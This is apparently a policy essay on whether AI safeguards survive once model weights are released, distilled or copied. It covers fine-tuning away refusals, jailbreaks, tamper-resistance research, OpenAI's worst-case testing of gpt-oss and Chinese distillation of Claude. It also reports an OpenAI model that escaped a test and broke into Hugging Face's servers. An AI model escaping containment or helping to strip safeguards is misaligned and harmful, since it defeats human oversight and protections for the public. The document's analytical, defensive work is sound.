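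Schwartz traced the citations to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, who claimed that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death. Thevet offered no evidence, knew no Arabic and was generally unreliable as a writer. A century later Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any such ban existed, though he noted that the belief was common.

A lost decree might still have existed, and some restrictions were real, such as the one that barred Müteferrika from printing religious books. But Blair explains that the story of a ban suited Europeans who wanted to show the East as backward and Ottoman historians who wanted to present printing as the start of a modern age. The ban is too doubtful to put in the table, and the low output of Ottoman presses is weak evidence for it, since people may not print for many reasons.

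### The argument that AI controls must fail too

Many people expect AI safeguards to follow the same course as export controls on encryption. The full argument has four premises:

1. Producers multiply. Developers that do not share the leaders' safeguards eventually build models with the same abilities.
2. Copies cannot be recalled. Once one of these developers publishes the weights, nobody can get them back.
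3. Rules cannot be fixed into the copy. People who hold the weights can remove whatever restrictions came with them.
4. No other chokepoint remains. Running or altering the model takes nothing that an authority could withhold.

The first three would be enough to let determined people, at least, defeat safeguards that depend on a few developers. The claim that all control must fail also requires that there be no other chokepoint, and many people who accept the rest of the argument reject that part.

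CEPS, a Brussels think tank, accepts that producers multiply. Discussing Anthropic's decision to hold back a model, it writes that such restraint works only until open models catch up (CEPS 2026). Özcan and colleagues accept the second and third premises. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models directly with encryption, writing that they "raise the same problem in a new form".

Gomes agrees that weights resemble encryption more than uranium centrifuges, but draws a different conclusion. Because people can copy the weights, he wants governments to move their controls to the chips that run them.

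### Muffett and the source code of Unix

The British security engineer Alec Muffett made the argument especially bluntly in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, published in January 2025. He was responding to a RAND report that urged AI companies to keep their weights on a few monitored systems and limit how many staff can access them. Muffett thought this was good advice for protecting a company's personnel records but "utterly useless" for anything as big as frontier model weights.

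Muffett's main precedent is Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities ran it and their researchers needed its source code, so AT&T supplied the code under strict legal conditions. People largely ignored the conditions. They copied the code, which Muffett compares to samizdat, and hoarded it for the influence it gave them. He dates the arrangement from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, whose code anyone could read, became a credible replacement. The companies selling Unix began competing on openness only in the mid-2000s, when most of their systems were already dying out.

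Muffett concluded that companies should give their technology away and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else, and that those relying on politicians to protect their lead would lose it. He thought openness was a big opportunity for China, Japan and India, and Chinese developers have taken that opportunity.

The Unix case fits the argument less neatly than Muffett suggests. People copied the source code for years without ending AT&T's control, because a business could not openly sell a product based on stolen code. AT&T lost control only when other programmers wrote a new system of their own. The case is good evidence that the number of producers grows, but it suggests that leaks alone may do limited damage to a company's market. The loss of control also took about twenty years, which would be a very long time in AI.

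Muffett was also mostly concerned with commercial leadership. AT&T lost little when one more student read the code, but a single leak of model weights could be very serious if they helped someone attack a power grid. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage replies to people who think that AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated states, or that trying to protect them would slow research too much. He agrees that protection is very hard, since an attacker has to succeed only once, but thinks it is sometimes worth attempting and that weights are a good focus. Better security cannot help with weights that a developer has chosen to publish.

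### Training costs, chips and delay

One objection to the historical comparison is that a joiner could build a printing press, while hardly anyone can train a leading AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and report that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China. They expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if past trends continue.

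The rising cost of frontier training limits the number of developers at the frontier, but not for long at any fixed level of ability. The same researchers also report that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. They write that a determined state can always build last year's model. If the worry is a particular dangerous ability rather than who has the best model, the falling cost of reaching that ability matters more than the rising cost of the frontier. High costs also offer no protection if a developer pays them and then gives the weights away.

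The argument about chips is a response to the claim that no other chokepoint remains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, argues that governments could monitor AI chips largely because making them is so complex and so few companies do it. It concedes that further research could greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Vermeer similarly cautions that controlling hardware might not work if people could easily create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. The nuclear comparison would then be much weaker, and AI would look much more like encryption.

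Others accept that control will probably end but argue that delaying the spread is still worthwhile. The encryption rules delayed browsers with strong encryption abroad by around five years, and Biddle and colleagues estimated that copy protection typically lasted months to years. Even a few months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. The useful part of a delay is the time defenders have to prepare, which could be much shorter than the whole delay.

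Delay also causes harm, some of which appears much later. Vermeer notes that allowing weak, exportable encryption contributed to flaws that researchers found as recently as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organizations. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency lobbying group Coin Center, describes a more recent case in which a safeguard hindered a defender. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the closed models it first used refused to process the attacker's commands. It completed the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

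## Which AI safeguards survive when weights are downloaded

Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 because the safeguards on closed models interfered with its work, and an attacker can switch models for the same reason. Downloading a model copies the safeguards trained into its weights but not those run by its host. Researchers have spent years trying to make the trained-in safeguards harder to remove.

### What each safeguard needs

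A request to a closed model passes through several safeguards. The user needs an account, and some developers also verify the user's identity for the riskiest abilities. A filter, usually a smaller AI model, reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The main model may then refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. If it answers, another filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The company also monitors conversations for signs of misuse and can ban the account.

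Other safeguards apply to the model as a whole. The developer can patch weaknesses or withdraw the model. It can also restrict release to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Nobody retrains the model | Remains, weakened |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training data | Nobody teaches the model what it missed | Remains, weakened |
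| Input and output filters | Control of the machines that run the model | Ends at once |
| Monitoring | Access to users' conversations | Ends at once |
| Identity checks | Control over who gets access | Ends at once |
| Account bans | Users who depend on an account | Ends at once |
| Patches | The power to replace every copy in use | Ends at once for existing copies |
| Restricted release | Weights that stay private | Ends at once |
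| Withdrawal | The power to shut down every copy | Ends at once |

A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily disable them.

Another company can restore some of the lost safeguards if it hosts the model. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, will probably reach it through a cloud company, which could filter requests and ban abusers much as a developer does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Filters like this can help open models pass the ordinary-user test, but they don't restrain someone who rents bare servers and runs the model without a filter.

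### How easily people remove refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning could remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They spent less than 20 cents doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less, so a company could damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

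Retraining can still remove safeguards from newer models. OpenAI's researchers retrained the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the retrained model refused close to 0 percent of these requests and did about as well as before on a hard science test. Casper and colleagues note that even a safeguard that withstands thousands of rounds of retraining may take only minutes to undo, at a cost of tens of dollars.

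Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to retrain one themselves. Casper said in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a quick search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models altered to remove safeguards. This is close to what Biddle and colleagues called "break once, break everywhere". Refusal training in an open model is therefore a weak barrier to ordinary users as well as determined actors, at least for models small enough to run at home.

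Removing refusals also matters more as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without their safeguards and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew with model size. A small model without refusals may still lack the knowledge needed to give dangerous help.

### Tests of open models in 2026

Several organizations have recently tested how much the safeguards on leading open models hinder users before anyone removes them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and judged them four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests as largely unimpeded by safeguards. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not persistently enough to disrupt the testing much.

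The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved writing working attacks on software but stated no bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

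In August 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can be used for good or harm). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web reported these findings, citing a TechCrunch article.

SaferAI and CAISI probably used different kinds of task, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse people who say they are criminals, so a criminal could probably avoid refusal by describing the job as security research. Opus 4.7's refusals would also block defenders doing honest work, a problem Hugging Face had with other closed models.

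CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's refusal training intact. It calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they could also remove the refusals. The results for Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together in July, are probably a lower bound too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

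Closed models can be jailbroken too. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every user at once, whereas a jailbreak that works on a copy of GLM-5.2 downloaded today will still work on that copy in ten years.

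### Training models to resist tampering

Developers want trained-in safeguards that are hard to undo. Researchers usually measure this tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. If the dangerous ability comes back after 50 steps, the safeguard was weak.

The most direct approach is to add resistance to attacks at the end of training. Some methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for staying safe afterward. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text but process other text normally.

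Defenses against hostile fine-tuning have done badly in independent tests. Developers often report that a defense withstood thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps when someone else ran the attack. The defenses that last longest tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

This is likely because training added at the end mostly suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. A model trained on a textbook about viruses and then trained not to discuss them still holds much of the textbook in its weights, and a little retraining can bring it back.

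### Leaving the knowledge out

If suppressing a model's knowledge doesn't work, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them.

Their filter worked in two stages. The team first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, they used a small AI model to decide whether to keep it. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8 percent of the main training data.

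The team tested the models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Such multiple-choice tests are easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

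They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers closely related to the test. The filtered models still withstood this after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

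O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But their filters also removed many harmless documents, and the researchers warn that this could change a model in ways standard tests miss.

Ten thousand steps also isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to $200 to rent at ordinary prices. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little extra. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training data. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. An AI model might now do part of that work, which would lower the cost.

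Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together, but none of the defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

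Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to help criminals from almost any part of its training data.

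Hacking may be the hardest case. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably end up with a poor programming assistant that few people would download. The best evidence for filtering comes from biology, but the 2026 tests that worried AISI and CAISI most were about hacking.

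### Removable modules

Filtering removes the same knowledge from the model for every user, including virologists with a good reason to ask. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way around this called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio, a software company, developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer of the model for each dangerous subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but when it trains on virology, GRAM partly or wholly freezes the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the virology module. The developer can later remove most of that knowledge by deleting the module. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, from one with every module to one with none.

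The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized type of code. Deleting a module removed that ability nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting model resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. A more conventional method, which makes a finished model forget the subject, failed under the same attack.

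GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering treated all the unlabelled text as harmless, so dangerous knowledge from it spread through the whole model. With GRAM, much of that knowledge still went to the right module. This may be the method's most useful property, because any developer working with trillions of words will have a lot of text without correct labels.

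A developer could use such a model to publish the general weights and keep the dangerous modules on its own servers for vetted customers. The team designed GRAM mainly for hosted models, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it in July 2026 as a possible way to make open models safer. He also wrote that applying guardrails to open-weight models or monitoring their use is very difficult. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that view, though AISI says much the same.

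Developers could also hold back part of an ordinary model, so that users run most of it themselves but depend on the developer's servers for the rest. Casper and colleagues do not find this very promising, because attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part and a model that must contact a server for every word is slow. Encrypting the weights so that people can run the model without reading them is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

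### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest GRAM model had 5 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many as the filtered models and 560 times as many as the GRAM model. O'Brien and colleagues did not train the filtered models to follow instructions. Every commercial chatbot needs this training, and Roland and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem for GRAM.

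The trend with size is somewhat encouraging. Roland and colleagues removed a subject from the training data of models in seven sizes, starting at 50 million parameters, and compared each with a model of the same size trained on everything. The larger models were set back further, and retraining them recovered less. But they still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller models did, and an attacker cares about how much a model knows in absolute terms. A much larger model might also work out missing facts from related ones that the filter let through.

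Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges other limitations. The experiments measured how well a model predicted text about a subject, not whether it could help someone use that knowledge. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

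Even a perfect version of these methods would be useful for only a limited time. An attacker would not spend more on breaking a safeguard than it costs to train an equivalent model without one, and that cost keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Developers also have to choose to use these methods. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

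### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Most developers have tested only the version they plan to release, usually by counting how often it refuses. Because anyone can retrain the model, these tests provide little evidence of how it will behave after release.

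OpenAI took a more demanding approach with gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking with the usual software tools. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

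On OpenAI's own scale for dangerous abilities, a model rated "High" in biology can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High, and with open models from three Chinese developers.

Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

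The version trained for hacking was barely better than the original. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every attempt to break into a simulated network. Its problems were mostly general, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, so more training on hacking helped little. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither altered version reached High. OpenAI then released the model.

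OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but the team found that the model had about as much biology knowledge as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This suggests that a mild filter achieves very little. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, which used a much stronger filter that removed nearly all of the dangerous material.

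This kind of test is much better than counting refusals. When Casper and colleagues published their review in 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported anything like it. Z.ai did announce in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

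The main limit of OpenAI's test is that it compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025. This matters less each month for gpt-oss, because much stronger open models now exist and few attackers would choose an old one. But it matters a lot if developers keep judging new models by comparison with those already available. If each new open model were three points better on some dangerous skill than the best existing one, every release would look like a small step, yet ten of them would add up to 30 points. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

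The test also used the tools and training methods of 2025, while the weights will stay in circulation indefinitely. The researchers listed several ways they might have underestimated the model, including small training sets and simple software around it. Other people can try better methods every year, and OpenAI cannot undo the release.

### Image generators

The production of image generators has already spread far beyond a few developers. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture and could run on a good home graphics card. It came with a filter that blanked out sexual images, but users could turn it off.

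That November the company released a second version after removing most sexual images from the training data. Many users complained about the results and went on using the first version, which Stability AI could not recall. Others fine-tuned it to produce pornography and shared the altered models. Filtering the data affected what the second version could draw, but not the copies of the first version that people had already downloaded.

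Some people used these models to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, says offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where no company can check the output. Casper quotes this finding in his talk, and he and his colleagues write that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

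The foundation confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The real number is certainly higher, because the count includes only videos its analysts found. The count also does not separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones. Part of the rise must come from video generators improving so quickly that year.

Some larger figures are misleading. The main American clearinghouse for reports of abuse images received more than a million connected with AI in 2025, but the great majority came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it was collecting to train models. The total is therefore very weak evidence of how many images people generated.

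Closed services can also cause harm on a large scale. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualized pictures of real people in 11 days, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated that around 23,000 of the pictures appeared to show children. Grok was easier to use than any downloaded model, and its safeguards were poor.

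After public outcry and pressure from regulators, X restricted the feature within weeks. Nobody can restrict copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers in the same way. Many countries have made it a crime to create or possess such images, but police have to find offenders one at a time.

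## How capable models come to exist outside the leading developers

Publishing a capable model's weights is the simplest of four ways it can end up outside the control of the leading developers, who at the end of 2026 are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stable Diffusion reached home computers because its developer published the weights.

| Route | What it takes | What the recipient copies | Rough cost | What could stop it |
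| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate release | A developer willing to publish | The whole model | Almost nothing to download | The developer's own decision, or a law |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers and a decent model to train on them | Some of the stronger model's skills | Millions of dollars for a large campaign | Blocked accounts, hidden reasoning, filtered answers |
| Theft | A break-in or a disloyal insider | The whole model | From a hard drive to a spy agency's budget | Better security at the developer |
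| Independent training | Chips, data and skilled researchers | Nothing, apart from published methods | Upwards of $100 million a year in computing | A shortage of chips, money or skill |

A single model can involve several of these routes. Moonshot designed and trained Kimi K3, allegedly improved it with answers from Anthropic's Claude, and then gave it away.

### Why developers publish weights

Chinese companies published most of the largest open models of 2026. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. By then Alibaba had promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay in August. In November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according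 to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

The main recent releases from outside the leading developers are Mistral's Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters and came out in late October, and Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that Amazon was offering Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

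China's industry ministry says that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because software often downloads the same model again whenever a company starts a new server. The total also counts a small laptop model the same as K3. A more useful figure is Chinese models' share of downloads on Hugging Face, which the site put at 41 percent for the year to July.

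Giving away such an expensive product can still make money. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of infrastructure spending. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's income from paid access has reportedly tripled since K3's release, which makes sense because few people can afford to run the model themselves.

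Developers that trail the leaders also give up less by publishing their weights. They can't charge as much as the developer of the best model, and many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. Published weights avoid this problem because customers can run them on their own machines. Sharma quotes Malaysian officials describing Chinese open models as "something you can control".

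Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also sees a national strategy. China once lent poorer countries the money to buy telephone networks from Huawei, and they then depended on Huawei for upgrades. Open models could have a similar effect, since a government can keep its copy of K3 forever but will soon want the next version. Sharma concedes that the dependence is limited so far, because adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days.

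These motives could change. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed, and the Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its developers' best models. But any one of several companies can supply the world with a capable open model, so most of them could stop publishing without ending the supply.

### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named the method in 2015. In their version, the student trains on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible answer. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent, "Lyon" 6 percent and "banana" almost nothing, the student learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

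A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text, so the student model has to learn from that. For each word in the teacher model's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make that word a little more probable, given the question and the words so far. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote.

Training a model to imitate a leading developer's model can be very cheap. In March 2023, a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them. Both steps together cost less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, answered short requests much as OpenAI's model did, though it often got facts wrong.

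Distillers now want a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers. The reasoning is especially valuable because a student model that learns it can apply it to other problems. The teacher can also write practice tasks and grade the student's attempts. None of this reveals the teacher's weights or design. The student must already be fairly capable, so a distiller has to start with its own model or someone else's open one.

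A distilled model can easily be made without its teacher's safeguards, because distillation does not copy the teacher's filters and whoever trains the model can remove any refusals from the training examples.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies gained access anyway through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers.

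| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
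| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime, another Chinese company, of buying transcripts from data vendors. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies.

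If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens (a guess), Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens. People's Daily reports that the initial training of a Qwen-based model used 36 trillion, or 120 times as many. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6, the answers would have cost about $7.5 million, not counting the prompts. So distillation on this scale can't replace ordinary training, but it is a cheap way to improve a model that has already been trained.

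Blocking distillation is hard because a single request looks like normal work. Distillation can be recognized only when thousands of similar requests arrive from coordinated accounts. Banned accounts are also easy to replace. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

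Only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But others have made similar claims. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited disclosures by OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies presumably got much of their evidence from the American companies, so their accusation may not be fully independent confirmation.

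### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, five days before K3's weights came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3.

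Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's announcement dates Fable's general launch to 9 June, which would make the gap about five weeks.

Either gap is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But distillation usually comes near the end of training, and a few weeks might be enough. The timing is therefore good evidence against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but weaker evidence against the claim that Fable's answers improved it.

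The day before Kratsios made his accusation, Moonshot denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's design, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 for undermining the commercial returns on frontier models, but he accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

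Anthropic's September findings support part of the accusation. They describe Moonshot collecting reasoning from Claude Opus, an older and weaker line than Fable, on a large scale and using it for training. The only attempt to distill Fable that they describe was by Z.ai. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is now fairly detailed, though one-sided, but there is still no public evidence that it distilled Fable, the model Kratsios named. China's Commerce Ministry maintains that the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

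Many people in the industry object to calling distillation "theft". Several experts Shen quotes point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter in which they asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes distillation as a technique every major lab uses.

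Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller model from one's own larger one, and Anthropic agrees. It objects to distilling a competitor's model through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. A court could find those accounts fraudulent and still hold that anyone may train on text they obtained honestly. Whether such training is legal matters more for how far capability spreads than whether the accounts were fraudulent, because a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never open a fake account itself.

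### Whether Claude's filters limited what K3 could learn

K3 does well on general tests but badly at producing working attacks on software, scoring 32 percent on a test where the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. The American models scored so high partly because the testers had turned off the models' filters, which distillers cannot do.

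If this is right, a filter that stops customers from misusing Claude today also keeps dangerous skills out of other companies' later models, including open ones. The filter's designers may not have had this second effect in mind.

When several models have the skill a distiller wants, what can be copied depends on the least guarded one. The best evidence for this concerns Z.ai. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distill Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, and gave up because Fable's filters spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 was still so good at exploiting security flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing it. Fable's filters seem to have changed where Z.ai got its examples without keeping the skills out of GLM-5.3.

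There are other plausible explanations for K3's low score:

- K3 may simply be some months behind at everything, and a hard hacking test may show this more clearly than a general one. Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking since early 2025.
- Moonshot says it concentrates on programming, finance, law and science. It may not have tried to make K3 good at attacking software.
- Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in less familiar work. Kratsios argued in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers, that such models only appear to match the originals.

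Two of Anthropic's findings also count against the filter theory. Moonshot mostly used Opus, and Z.ai considered at least one version of Opus poorly guarded. Anthropic's experiments also indicate that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from examples that hardly mention either, because better general reasoning helps with both. K3's score alone can't show whether the theory is right. A fairer test would be to distill the same student from a filtered teacher and again from an unfiltered one, then compare the results.

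Withholding a model from the public appears to protect it from distillation better than filtering does. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use.

### Stolen weights

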